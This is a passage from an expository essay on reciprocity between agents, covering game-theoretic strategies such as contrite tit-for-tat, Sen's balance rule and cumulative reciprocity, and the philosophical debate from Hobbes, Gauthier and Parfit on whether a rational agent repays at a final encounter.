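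| Totals after four | A 4, B 4 | A 9, B 5 | A 7, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |
| Given to a constant refuser in ten encounters | 1 | 4 on average | 5 | 1 |

The pair loses least when B overlooks the mistake, but A ends up 1 better off than if it had never erred, so a partner that always forgave would encourage deliberate "mistakes". Win-stay lose-shift also restores mutual help but leaves A 4 ahead of B. The pair loses more under contrition than when B overlooks the mistake, and B loses 2 despite doing nothing wrong. But contrition is the only one of the four rules that both restores mutual help and leaves the two agents even.

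### Standing, and the debt it creates

A contrite agent has to distinguish B's justified refusal from an unprovoked one. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed doing this by giving each agent a good or bad standing. As Boerlijst and colleagues define it, an agent is in good standing if it helped in the previous encounter, or if it refused while it was in good standing and its partner wasn't. Any other refusal puts it in bad standing. A contrite agent helps unless it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

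A's mistake puts A in bad standing. A then owes B one act of help and has to accept one refusal from B without retaliating. Once A has helped, it is back in good standing. B stays in good standing throughout because its refusal was justified.

This is a debt, even though the rule is purely strategic, and A has a selfish reason to repay it. At w = 0.9, repaying at once gives A −1 in this encounter and future encounters worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, for a total of 17. If A waits one encounter, it gets 0 now and 0.9 × 17 = 15.3 later. Repaying at once is at least as good as waiting whenever w ≥ c/b, the same condition as before. B also gains from collecting, because it gets 3 in this encounter if it refuses to help and 2 if it helps, and the future is the same either way. In ordinary tit-for-tat, B's retaliation would have started a feud.

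In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd studied which strategies are evolutionarily stable when agents sometimes make mistakes. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Boyd showed that a modified tit-for-tat can be stable in this sense, but so can always refusing to cooperate.

Under this rule, A owes a debt only if B asks for help and A wrongly refuses. Receiving help creates no debt, unlike in the usual sense of owing a favour, so A's standing didn't change when B spent its hour checking A's calculation. The debt is also always one act of help, so an agent that refused five times in a row regains good standing as easily as one that refused once. Rules that add up all past favours treat these two agents very differently.

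Standing fails when the two agents disagree about what happened. Suppose A helps, but B mistakenly believes A refused. B considers A in bad standing and refuses in turn, believing this is justified and expecting A to accept it. A sees an unprovoked refusal, puts B in bad standing and refuses in the next encounter. B thought the matter was settled, so it sees A's refusal as a new offence. The two take turns refusing, as tit-for-tat agents do, and each is sure that the other started it. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist if agents make mistakes in perception as well as in carrying out their choices. They propose another rule, Prudent Pavlov, which uses a simpler marker than standing and can withstand both kinds of mistake.

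### When other agents are watching

If A and B will never meet again, B can't reward or punish A, but others who learn what A did can. Zhu and colleagues consider a population in which no pair meets twice. If only the giver and the receiver know what happened, self-interested agents always refuse to help. If everyone can see every choice, cooperation can last if agents value a gain in the next round at least c/b as much as the same gain now. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is again one third. One policy that works is to help only those who have never refused anyone. Truthful public reports from receivers can replace direct observation, but cooperation collapses if every receiver lies.

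Permanent exclusion is a harsh penalty for a single mistake, so agents need a way to update reputations. The simplest is image scoring, which Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. An agent's reputation rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, whoever the other party was. In the strict version, reputation depends only on the agent's latest act.

Suppose B refuses to help C for no reason, and A then refuses to help B because of it. Under strict image scoring, A now looks just as bad as B. When D meets A, D refuses to help and loses reputation too, although both A and D were only applying the rule. A self-interested A would foresee this and help B, since refusing saves 1 now but puts help worth 3 at risk. If everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes B for refusing C.

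The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for better rules. They paired rules for judging a donor, based on its act, its own standing and the recipient's standing, with rules for when to help. Eight of these combinations, now known as the "leading eight", could keep cooperation high and resist invasion by other behaviour. The table shows how their judgements of a donor compare with those of strict image scoring.

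| What the donor does | Image scoring | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a recipient in good standing | Good | Good |
| Refuses a recipient in good standing | Bad | Bad |
| Is in good standing and refuses a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Good |
| Is in good standing and helps a recipient in bad standing | Good | Norms differ |
| Is in bad standing and helps a recipient in bad standing | Good | Norms differ |
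| Is in bad standing and refuses a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Norms differ |

The third row solves A's problem by letting A refuse B and keep its good reputation. A then has no reason to help B merely to protect that reputation, and D has no reason to refuse A. The first row lets B recover by helping someone in good standing. The norms differ only in the last three rows, each of which has two possible verdicts, so there are eight norms. Sugden's standing is one of them when agents apply it to the whole population. Under it, the donor is good in the first two of those three rows and bad in the last.

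These norms need more information than image scoring does. To judge A's refusal, D has to know that B was in bad standing at the time. If D never heard what B did to C, A's refusal looks unprovoked, and D and A can stop cooperating, just as the two contrite agents did after B misread A's help.

### Own experience or reputation

If B has helped A but refused C, direct reciprocity favours helping B and indirect reciprocity favours refusing. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) models agents that can give different weights to how a partner treated them and how it treated others. A always updates its opinion of B after dealing with B. When A sees B deal with someone else, it updates with a probability set by its strategy. If that probability is zero, A ignores what B did to C, and if it is one, A judges B by B's most recent action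 towards anyone.

In the model, direct reciprocity alone can sustain full cooperation only if the chance that a given pair meets again exceeds c/b, or 33% with the usual numbers. For indirect reciprocity alone, the formula that Pal and colleagues derive gives a threshold of about 1% if there are 50 agents and observers misread 1% of what they see. The threshold is so low because A loses the goodwill of everyone who sees it refuse, so it hardly matters whether A meets the same partner again. But this advantage disappears if observers misread a third of what they see, and if they misread 35%, indirect reciprocity can't sustain cooperation at all.

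The results were broadly similar in simulations with b = 5 and c = 1, where the whole population used one form of reciprocity. When a pair had a 50% chance of meeting again, only indirect reciprocity led to cooperation. At 99%, direct reciprocity produced more cooperation than indirect. So if A and B work together every week, A should rely mainly on its own dealings with B. If A rarely meets the same agent twice, it needs to know how B treated C. Both conclusions depend on how reliable the reports are.

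Pal and colleagues also included generalized reciprocity, in which A treats B the way A's last partner treated A. A favour from C would then make A help B. This gives agents much less reason to help, because B's refusal to help A mostly affects how A treats other agents. In a population of 50 with b = 3, c = 1 and a 90% chance of meeting again, direct reciprocators can forgive 63% of refusals before helping stops being worthwhile, while generalized reciprocators can forgive less than 4%. Repayment is therefore better at encouraging more favours when it goes to the agent that gave the favour, or at least to agents known to give.

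### Remembering more than the last encounter

Tit-for-tat forgets everything but the partner's latest move, so nine years of help count for nothing after one refusal. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, asked how far an agent that remembers more can forgive. They looked for "partner" strategies, which always help a partner that has always helped and give it no reason to stop. If A only counts B's refusals in the last n encounters, and the game goes on indefinitely, then after k refusals A may help with probability at most

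1 − (k/n) × (c/b)

With b = 3, c = 1 and a memory of ten encounters, A can help at most 97% of the time after one refusal and 67% after ten. Each remembered refusal has to lower the limit by about 3.3 percentage points. A longer memory lets A react more mildly to any one refusal, because the refusal affects A's choices for longer.

Some strategies that look sensible break this limit. An agent that uses tit-for-two-tats refuses to help only after its partner has refused twice in a row, so a partner that refuses every second time is never penalised. That partner's payoff alternates between 3 and 2, averaging 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get by always helping. It exploits the agent's forgiveness while still doing it regular favours.

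Glynatsi and colleagues then simulated populations whose members learn by imitation and remember one to three encounters. Longer memory increased cooperation when agents could respond to the order of their partner's moves, but not when they only counted them. An agent that only counts can't tell a partner that refused to help and has since made up for it from one that used to help and has just stopped.

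The benefit of a longer memory may depend on the population. Nowak found in 2026 that remembering one encounter was enough to reach the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried, if the population was large and agents often experimented with new strategies. Agents needed to remember a second encounter only in some other games, where the best outcome is to take turns. The 2024 simulations assumed that new strategies appear rarely, and their agents responded only to their partner's moves, whereas Nowak's could also respond to their own last move.

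In Nowak's simulations, populations of reciprocators usually stopped cooperating after they drifted into leniency and no longer checked past conduct. When everybody helps, an agent that would punish a refusal earns the same as one that wouldn't, so forgiving agents can become more common until there are enough of them for refusers to exploit. In large populations, regular experimentation produced a mixture of strategies that slowed this drift. With 1,000 agents and strong selection, cooperation held nearly all the time when each agent had between a 0.5% and a 5% chance of switching to a random strategy at each update.

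### Whether A owes B anything

Someone who believes in obligations of gratitude can accept these results and still object that they leave out the obligation. In the model, a contrite agent "owes" help only in the sense that helping is its best move. At w = 0.2, helping would lower A's payoff by 1 now in return for future cooperation worth 0.5, so a self-interested A would not help. Refusing is then the right choice by the model's standard, and the model has no way to represent the idea that A wronged B by refusing.

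Defenders of the strategic view can reply that the payoffs are enough to explain why agents help those who help them, refuse those who refuse, and make amends after a lapse, which is all the view is meant to explain. The feeling of owing something may be part of how people follow such a policy, since someone who feels guilty after letting a friend down doesn't have to estimate w before making amends. Sigmund, Boerlijst and Nowak (1998), in *Automata and inner states for repeated games*, suggest that the repeated prisoner's dilemma could help to explain how inner states such as contrition and outrage emerged.

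This reply shows that A and B could keep up a long exchange of favours without any real obligation between them. It doesn't rule out an obligation, because explaining how people came to believe in one doesn't settle whether the belief is true. The reply also makes the strategic account less complete, because if A acts directly from guilt, A may repay B even when w is far below one third. The benefits of past cooperation could explain why A feels guilt, but they wouldn't make this repayment profitable.

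## Deciding by a running balance of favours

The strategies above treat all favours as equal, because in the donation game every favour takes 1 from the giver and gives 3 to the receiver. But requests between working agents can take five minutes or a whole day. An agent can allow for this by keeping a balance of favours for each partner and using it to decide how much to do for that partner next.

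### Sen's rule

Sen's *Reciprocity* (1996) gives an example of what goes wrong when agents don't keep a running balance of favours. Suppose B spends five minutes collecting A's photographs from a shop, then asks A for a two-hour lift to the airport. Under tit-for-tat, A agrees because B helped last time. If B asks for more lifts before A needs anything again, A keeps agreeing, since B has still never refused. If A returned exactly one favour for each one received, the extra lifts would stop, but A would still give two hours for five minutes.

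Cooperation also can't start if A and B only help agents that have already helped them, because neither will go first. Tit-for-tat avoids this because its users help in the first encounter, but Sen thought it was just as reasonable to assume that they start by refusing.

He proposed that A should help B with a probability that depends on the cost of the request and on the balance between them:

chance of helping = 1 / (1 + exp((C − β × Cavg − balance) / τ))

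C is the extra cost to A of doing what B asks, and Cavg is the average cost of A's tasks. The balance is the cost A has saved through B's help minus the cost A has incurred by helping B. The constant β sets how large a favour A will risk for an agent it has no history with, and τ sets how gradually the chance that A helps falls as C rises. A has a 50% chance of helping when C equals β × Cavg plus the balance.

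Suppose A's tasks cost 10 on average, β is 0.5 and τ is 2. The chances of A helping are then:

| Balance with the asker | Request costing 2 | Request costing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −8 (A has given more) | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 8 (A has received more) | 0.996 | 0.82 |

Each unit of past help offsets one unit of present cost. An agent with a balance of 8 has the same chance of getting a favour that costs 10 as a stranger has of getting one that costs 2. Unlike Marsh's percentage discount, this method accounts for the size of past favours. In the airport example, the errand would add to the balance only what it saved A, which would offset little of the cost of a two-hour drive.

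Sen relied on randomness to start cooperation by having A sometimes grant a stranger's request. But the allowance β × Cavg could start it without randomness. If τ were close to zero, A would grant nearly every first request costing less than 5 and refuse nearly every one costing more. Randomness mainly gives costlier first requests some chance of success. Sen did not claim that his formula was the best one or the only one that would work.

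### The delivery simulation

Sen tested the rule on simulated agents that delivered packets from a central depot to destinations one to three units along each of four roads. An agent could ask another that was about to take the same road to carry its packet too, but only if this added less work for the helper than it saved the asker. He set β at 0.5 and τ at 0.75, and ran each experiment on ten random sets of deliveries.

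Agents that always helped one another travelled about a third less than agents that worked alone, and agents using the balance rule did almost as well. Sen's explanation is that, after enough dealings, they come to treat each other the way those that always help do.

The way the accounts work probably explains why. Sen states that B's balance with A is the negative of A's balance with B, but under his definition this is true only if a favour saves the receiver exactly what it costs the giver. In the simulation, favours always saved more than they cost. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, A and B each have a balance of +2 after one favour in each direction, and +20 after ten. Each agent's account then shows that the other has been generous, so both agents become more willing to help.

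Sen also added selfish agents, which asked for help but never gave any. When there were few deliveries, the selfish agents did better than the balance-keepers, because they could get a little help from each one before it refused them. With enough deliveries, the balance-keepers learned to refuse them and finished ahead.

Tit-for-tat agents had lower average costs than balance-keepers, but by less than 5%. One reason is that balance-keepers sometimes refuse worthwhile requests from agents they have already helped a lot. But tit-for-tat spread the work much less evenly, and Sen doubted that a real group would tolerate such an uneven split.

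The balance rule also ignores refusals. If B turns A down, the balance doesn't change, so A is as likely to help B as before. A tit-for-tat agent would stop helping B at once. Sen suggested lowering the balance after each refusal.

### Past help or expected help

Sen thought that an agent helps another if it expects to benefit later, but that a general method of predicting such benefits would be very hard to build, so he used the balance of favours instead. Although his agents appear to be returning favours, they do so for the sake of future benefits.

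In *Helping based on future expectations*, Saha, Sen and Dutta (2003) replaced the past balance with a forecast. Their agents compared the cost of helping now with what they expected to save through future dealings with the agent asking for help. The agents had different skills, and the experiments varied those skills and the mix of jobs. The rule was robust and adjusted well to these changes.

The two rules disagree when the past is a poor guide to the future. Suppose B has built up a balance of 8 but is leaving for good. With the numbers in the table, if A uses the balance rule, it has an 82% chance of granting B a favour that costs 10. If A uses the forecast, it expects no more help from B and refuses. Suppose instead that D has just arrived, with a skill that A will need every week. The balance rule gives D an 8% chance of getting the same favour, while the forecast could easily justify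 granting it.

If skills and needs stay much the same, the agents that have helped A most will usually help it most in future. The balance is then nearly as good a guide as a forecast of future help, and it is easier to calculate. It is also harder to manipulate, because B can exaggerate its future help to A more easily than its past help.

Biswas and Sen, in *Reciprocating with learned models* (1998), tested a different use of prediction. Some of their balance-keeping agents learned which others were likely to help and approached only those they thought more than 90% likely to agree. The rest asked everyone in turn. Asking everyone worked best when each request took less than 1/230 of a unit of time. Prediction worked best between 1/230 and 1/80, and above that agents did better on their own. The agents used their predictions only to decide whom to ask, so the experiment doesn't show whether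 an agent should consider the past or the future when another asks it for help.

### How much imbalance to allow

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, propose a simpler tally for two agents, A and B, who each choose whether to help in every encounter. A counts how often each of them has refused, and helps as long as B's refusals do not outnumber its own by more than a fixed tolerance.

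Keeping a running balance prevents the feuds that a single mistake causes between tit-for-tat agents. Suppose the tolerance is zero and A refuses by mistake. B refuses once in return, which evens the balance, so the pair recovers just as two contrite agents would. If the tolerance is 1, B overlooks the first mistake.

The tolerance also limits what A can lose. With a tolerance of 2, A gives three hours to an agent that never helps, then stops. Li and colleagues prove that if the game goes on forever, a cumulative reciprocator and its partner end up with the same average payoff, whatever the partner does. But that average can be low, and it is about zero if the partner always refuses.

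In the simulations, a few cumulative reciprocators could take over a population of agents that always refused to help, or one of tit-for-tat, generous or contrite agents. Cumulative reciprocators could not spread among agents that always helped, because the reciprocators sometimes retaliated for mistakes and so did slightly worse. When thousands of strategies competed, cumulative reciprocity was the most common if mutual help brought a modest reward, but win-stay lose-shift took over if the reward was high.

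Li and colleagues also had 172 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. For half the pairs, the computer reversed one decision in ten at random. Without these errors, all eight strategies they compared predicted people's choices equally well. With the errors, only cumulative reciprocity correctly predicted all 20 choices of a substantial number of players. However, the players saw a running total of how often each of them had cooperated, so they may have relied on a count they would not have kept themselves.

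Economists arrived at a similar limit by assuming that agents cannot always tell when a partner is able to help. In Markus Möbius's 2001 model, chances to do a favour come up at random, and only the agent that could do the favour knows about them. If B hasn't helped for a month, A can't tell whether B was unwilling or had no opportunity. But both know how many favours each has done. A therefore helps until B owes it a certain number of favours, and then waits for B to repay one.

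Without such a cap, B could keep accepting favours and claim it never had a chance to return them. *Helping Behavior in Large Societies* describes the same difficulty in a whole population, where agents lose nothing by refusing to help if others forgive them too readily.

A also has its own reason to stop, because each further favour takes longer to be repaid. Suppose B can repay at most one favour per encounter, and the continuation probability is 0.9. If B already owes nine favours, a tenth would be repaid after ten encounters at the earliest, so the repayment is worth at most 0.9¹⁰ × 3 = 1.05 to A now. That is slightly more than the 1 that A gives up by doing the favour. Repayment of an eleventh would be worth at most 0.94, so A should refuse. If the continuation probability were 0.5, A should let B owe only one favour at a time.

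Agents miss more opportunities to help when the cap on favours owed is low. If each chance to do a favour is equally likely to fall to A or B, and neither may owe more than K favours, they pass up one chance in every 2K + 1. They therefore miss a third of their chances when K is 1, a seventh when K is 3, and about 5% when K is 10.

Sen's rule also caps B's debt. When τ is close to zero, A helps only if B's debt, including the new favour, would stay below β × Cavg. With a larger τ, A sometimes refuses before B reaches this limit and sometimes helps afterwards.

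Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Kyle Bagwell (2013) found that a pair of agents can do better if debts shrink during periods when neither does the other a favour. This makes more sense if the debt exists to encourage future help than if it measures what the debtor has a duty to repay, since the debtor may have had no chance to repay.

### Judging a partner by its recent average

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, replace the lifetime account with an average of recent conduct. Their model is meant for partners such as a phone company and the developers who write apps for its phones. A compares B's latest act with B's own average over the last k periods, and responds according to

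tanh(κ × (latest act − recent average))

The tanh function keeps the response between −1 and 1, so even a very bad lapse provokes only limited retaliation. The constant κ sets how sensitive A is. A also multiplies the response by its trust in B and by a measure of how much it depends on B.

Suppose κ is 1 and B has given A an hour in every period. If B gives another hour, A's response is zero, because B has only done what it usually does. If B gives half an hour, the response is −0.46. But if D has never helped and now gives half an hour, the response to D is +0.46. A rewards D and penalises B for the same half hour, although B has given far more overall. Pant and Yu see an advantage in letting each partner set its own standard, because the standard then adapts when conditions change. However, A's response no longer reflects what A owes, and the calculation leaves out what A has given in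 return.

B can even gain by lapsing. Suppose A averages over four periods and B, after a long run of giving an hour each time, refuses once. The response to the refusal is −0.76. For the next four periods, B's usual hour is above its lowered average, and the response is +0.24 each time. If A's trust stays constant, these rewards add up to 0.98, more than the refusal took away. In the full model, the refusal also lowers A's trust, which reduces the later rewards. Pant and Yu calculate that cooperation returns to its usual level between k and 2k periods after a single lapse.

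### Favours of different kinds

One objection to keeping any running balance is that favours have no common unit. Suppose B checks a calculation for A, and A later introduces B to a useful colleague. A can compare the time each spent, but the introduction may have taken a minute and been worth more than the check.

In *Emergence of Stable Coalitions via Negotiation of Task Exchanges*, Dutta and Sen (2002) study agents that differ in skill. They score each job by the time it takes divided by the quality of the work, so a lower score is better. In a group of 30 agents with three specialities, a favour saved about 0.7 units on average between agents with the same speciality and about 10 between agents with different ones. Differences in skill can therefore make favours worth exchanging. Agents also helped each other more often across specialities, but much of that gap may only reflect the larger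 number of possible pairs. If each speciality had ten agents, each pair exchanged about 99 favours within a speciality and 129 across two.

Dutta and Sen could add up these favours because all their agents used the same formula for cost. A formula like this may be good enough for jobs that differ in speed and quality, but it doesn't help with the introduction unless A and B can agree on what an introduction is worth.

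### Disputes about the balance

Sen assumed that his agents measured help in the same way, and he called this assumption critical. He expected that agents would not develop lasting cooperation if they measured help very differently.

Some disagreement does no harm, as when A and B each believe they have received more than they gave. It does harm if each overvalues its own efforts. Suppose each counts a favour it gives as 2 and a favour it receives as 1. After one exchange both balances are −1, and after ten they are −10. Each thinks the other is taking advantage, and under Sen's rule both become less willing to help, although they have done the same amount for each other.

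The exchange can therefore survive a dispute about who owes whom, as long as each agent values what it gets more than what it gives. Biswas and Sen report that the balance rule held up in earlier experiments where agents were mistaken about how much help they had received.

Cumulative reciprocators count refusals, so they treat refusing a five-minute errand the same as refusing a two-hour drive. Sen criticised tit-for-tat for the same reason. A more detailed record is fairer when favours differ in size, but it gives the two agents more to disagree about.

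Keeping a running balance can also encourage wasteful favours. Sen notes that if A owes B, B may hand A a job that B could do more efficiently itself. The favour then takes A more effort than it saves B, and the pair would have been better off overall if B had cancelled the debt.

### Partners who do not keep count

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills describe communal relationships, in which people give according to need without keeping track. Many people would be hurt to learn that a friend kept a record of who had paid for dinner. If the closest and most reliable partners don't keep accounts, a running balance may be a poor model of how reciprocity should work.

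Li and colleagues accept that such bookkeeping may be rare among close friends, but they think it is useful early in a relationship, before the two trust each other. They add that friends are often comfortable with a temporary imbalance if things even out on average. The Max Planck Society's account of the work (2022) goes further and calls the strategy a perfect embodiment of friends' general sense of fairness. That seems too generous, since a cumulative reciprocator keeps an exact count and is relaxed only about how uneven it may become.

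Someone who thinks friends keep a running balance could say that close friends tolerate a very large imbalance. If A would put up with 50 unreturned favours, A wouldn't appear to be counting until B reached that limit. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any generosity between friends would fit a high enough tolerance.

Chen and Saxe (2026), in *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, studied when people expect turn-taking. They ran six experiments with 599 US adults in total. In the first four, participants read about everyday favours, such as one colleague buying another coffee, and judged who would do the favour next time. Participants could expect reciprocity, where the other person takes a turn, or precedent, where the same person does it again.

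When the first experiment described two people as equals, participants rated reciprocity at 4.75 out of 7 and precedent at 4.49. When one person had more power or status, reciprocity fell to 3.48 and precedent rose to 5.25. In later experiments, it made no difference whether the more powerful or the less powerful person had been generous. The cost of the favour hardly mattered either.

In the last experiment, participants played for points that earned them a bonus. They earned two points for receiving a favour, one for giving it, and none if both players chose the same role. After a successful first encounter with someone of a different rank, they usually kept the same roles, even if that meant giving again for the smaller reward. Chen and Saxe's statistical estimates correspond to a roughly 76% to 84% chance of this. Between equals, the chance was about 53%, so equals took turns more often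 than people of different rank, but still only about half the time.

These experiments offer limited support to the claim that close partners don't keep count of favours. Friends and cousins were among the equals, and participants expected them to take turns. Chen and Saxe didn't test very close relationships, such as marriage. Saxe suggested to MIT News in June 2026 that people in many intimate or unequal relationships don't bother to keep track of turns, because following a precedent is easier. This fits the results for unequal relationships well but is still a conjecture for intimate ones.

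Agents may also keep the account even for reasons other than getting help. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships* (2024), participants expected people to return a favour to show that they wanted an equal relationship. By checking B's calculation in return, A might be telling B how it sees their relationship, as well as reducing what it owes.

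An agent that kept the same kind of account for everyone would miss these differences. Suppose B is A's assistant and has checked A's calculations every week for a year. Most of Chen and Saxe's participants would probably expect B to check the next set too. If A had recorded each check as a favour, it would now owe B about fifty favours that neither of them expected A to repay.

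## Whether a rational agent repays when nothing more is to come

If A cares only about its own payoff, it seems to have no reason to repay B at their last encounter, since it has already benefited from B's hour and helping B would bring it nothing more. Philosophers who think a self-interested A should still repay have had to revise the usual account of rational choice.

### Hobbes's Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole argue against repaying. The Foole admits that people make covenants, Hobbes's word for binding agreements, and that breaking them may be called unjust. But he thinks reason directs each person to his own good, so he sees nothing unreasonable in someone breaking a covenant for his own benefit, especially if the gain puts him beyond the reach of other people's blame and power.

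Hobbes's answer covers the case in which one party "has performed already", as B has. He sets aside mutual promises that neither side has kept and nobody can enforce, since he thinks these bind no one. Without a government, he argues, nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs allies. Someone who deceives those who help him, and so shows that he thinks this reasonable, can join or stay in an alliance only if its members misjudge him. Even if they do, he couldn't have counted on their mistake, so deceiving his helpers was still unreasonable.

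This is a good argument for repaying whenever others might find out. If refusing saves A 1 and exclusion would take away 100, A should repay as long as the chance of discovery is above 1%. But A's reason for repaying is still to avoid exclusion. In a last encounter nobody learns what A did, so A can escape the penalty without anyone misjudging the evidence. Hobbes could reply that real agents are never so sure of secrecy. That may be true, but the Foole's argument still applies to an agent that is sure.

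### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) looks for an answer to the Foole that works even when cheating would benefit the cheater. He compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself. A constrained maximiser is disposed to give up some of its own gain to keep to fair arrangements that benefit everyone involved. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers can expect to do better if there are enough of them, and if they can usually recognise one another and avoid being taken in by straightforward maximisers.

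We can put illustrative numbers on these conditions. Suppose agents meet once in pairs, and each decides whether to help the other, with b = 3 and c = 1. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time, and then both help. Otherwise neither does. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind 20% of the time and helps it for nothing. If s is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, their expected payoffs are

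constrained: 0.9 × 2 × s − 0.2 × 1 × (1 − s)

straightforward: 0.2 × 3 × s

Constrained maximisers do better when s is above one seventh. If they make the mistake 50% of the time, they do better only when they are more than 62.5% of the population. If they make it 60% of the time, they never do better.

So far this shows only that the disposition is worth having. Gauthier also claims that the choices it produces are rational. He defends this claim in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which retells Hume's story of the two farmers. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he won't meet anyone from the district. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if he expects help in return.

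The farmer would therefore gain by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return the help. But he can't sincerely assure anyone that he will do what he knows he will have sufficient reason not to do. If he judges each act only by its later effects on his own life, he knows he won't return the help, so he can't give the assurance and he harvests alone.

Gauthier argues that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. With the usual numbers, harvesting alone brings him 0, and giving the assurance and honouring it brings him 2. Giving it and then breaking it would bring him 3, but he can't choose that course as a whole, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to honour it. He therefore has reason to help his neighbour, because helping is part of the best course he can choose.

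An objector might say that this is the stronger reason on the day of the assurance, but that the saving from not helping becomes the stronger reason once the harvest is in. Gauthier replies that a rational farmer would foresee the change and so couldn't give the assurance. The assurance is possible only if the reason to help is still the stronger one when it is time to help. He concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the acts it makes possible and those it leads to. He adds that A should keep a commitment only if it can still expect to end up better off than if it had made none.

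### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a similar case. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He asks the only other driver, a stranger, for a ride home and promises him a large reward when they arrive. But the man never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Both know that once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so the stranger doesn't believe the promise, and the man spends the night in the desert.

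An agent who knows he will break his promise can't solve the problem by deciding to keep it, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. He would have been better off if he had been trustworthy.

Later writers changed the case so that the traveller dies if the driver refuses. Suppose rescue is worth 100 to the traveller, the payment is 10, and being left behind is worth 0. The driver rescues only travellers he predicts will pay, and his prediction is correct with probability p, whether or not the traveller would pay. A traveller who would pay expects p × (100 − 10) = 90p. One who would not pay is rescued only when the driver is wrong, and expects 100(1 − p).

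| B's accuracy (p) | A would pay | A would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 54 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 89.1 | 1 |

Being a payer is better when 90p > 100(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 100/190, or about 0.53, so B only has to predict slightly better than chance. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a driver who foresees payment with a probability of 0.7. At that accuracy, a payer does more than twice as well as a non-payer in this example.

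In general, if the benefit is b and the repayment is c, p must exceed b/(2b − c). In A's calculation, b = 3 and c = 1, so the threshold is 0.6.

These figures compare two kinds of traveller before B has decided whether to stop. Once A is in the city, it has 90 if it pays and 100 if it keeps the money, whatever p was.

### From the disposition to the act

Parfit agreed that it can be rational to become trustworthy for selfish reasons, but denied that this makes each trustworthy act rational. In his example, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally.

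Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour is rational because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows its effects. The man then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing, but it results from a state that benefits him. On Gauthier's view, the burning would have to count as rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

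In his other main example, A and B live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. B tries to enslave A by threatening to blow them both up, so A makes itself disposed to ignore threats. This disposition once saved A's life. Then, in a momentary lapse, B threatens to set off the bomb unless A hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so A would soon be free if it gave in.

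Parfit uses the example to test three versions of the claim that it is rational to act on a useful disposition. The table also applies each version to the traveller.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent ... | In the city | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| had good reason to expect that acquiring it would improve its life | Pay | Keep the coconut and die |
| still has good reason to think that acquiring it improved its life | Pay | Keep the coconut and die |
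| has good reason to think that having it now improves its life | Keep the money | Give up the coconut |

According to Parfit, Gauthier began with the first version and moved to the second. Only the third gives a sensible answer on the island, but it also lets the traveller cheat. Being trustworthy helps A while it is asking for the ride but becomes a burden once it has arrived, unless it is already negotiating its next agreement when payment for the ride falls due. That exception doesn't apply in a last encounter, because there is no next agreement.

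Gauthier could try to separate promises from threats. MacIntosh (2022) distinguishes Gauthier's 1984 theory, meant to justify carrying out some threats as well as assurances, from his 1994 theory, meant to justify only assurances. The 1994 condition fits the traveller case well, since a traveller who pays ends with 90 and would have had 0 without the commitment. It also excludes most failed threats, because carrying them out leaves an agent worse off than if it had never made them. But it doesn't clearly deal with the island case, where A would have died long ago without its disposition.

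Gauthier's best support comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich man will give you a million dollars at midnight if he believes at that point that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Many people think it would be irrational to drink it once you have the money. If they are right, a rational person who knows this can't form the intention, and so doesn't get the money.

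Gauthier thinks a rational person would drink the toxin. He points out that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth, if that was needed to convince the rich man. Deciding to drink would earn the same million with less discomfort. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects this solution because he denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational.

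The straps don't settle the matter, because they take away the choice, and the puzzle is about someone who still has one. Parfit would accept both the straps and the resolution as good ways of getting the money, if you could manage them. His theory and Gauthier's recommend the same dispositions and differ only on whether the traveller who pays in the city, or the person who drinks in the morning, is then acting rationally. The calculation with p can't decide this, since both philosophers accept it.

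### What A should take as given

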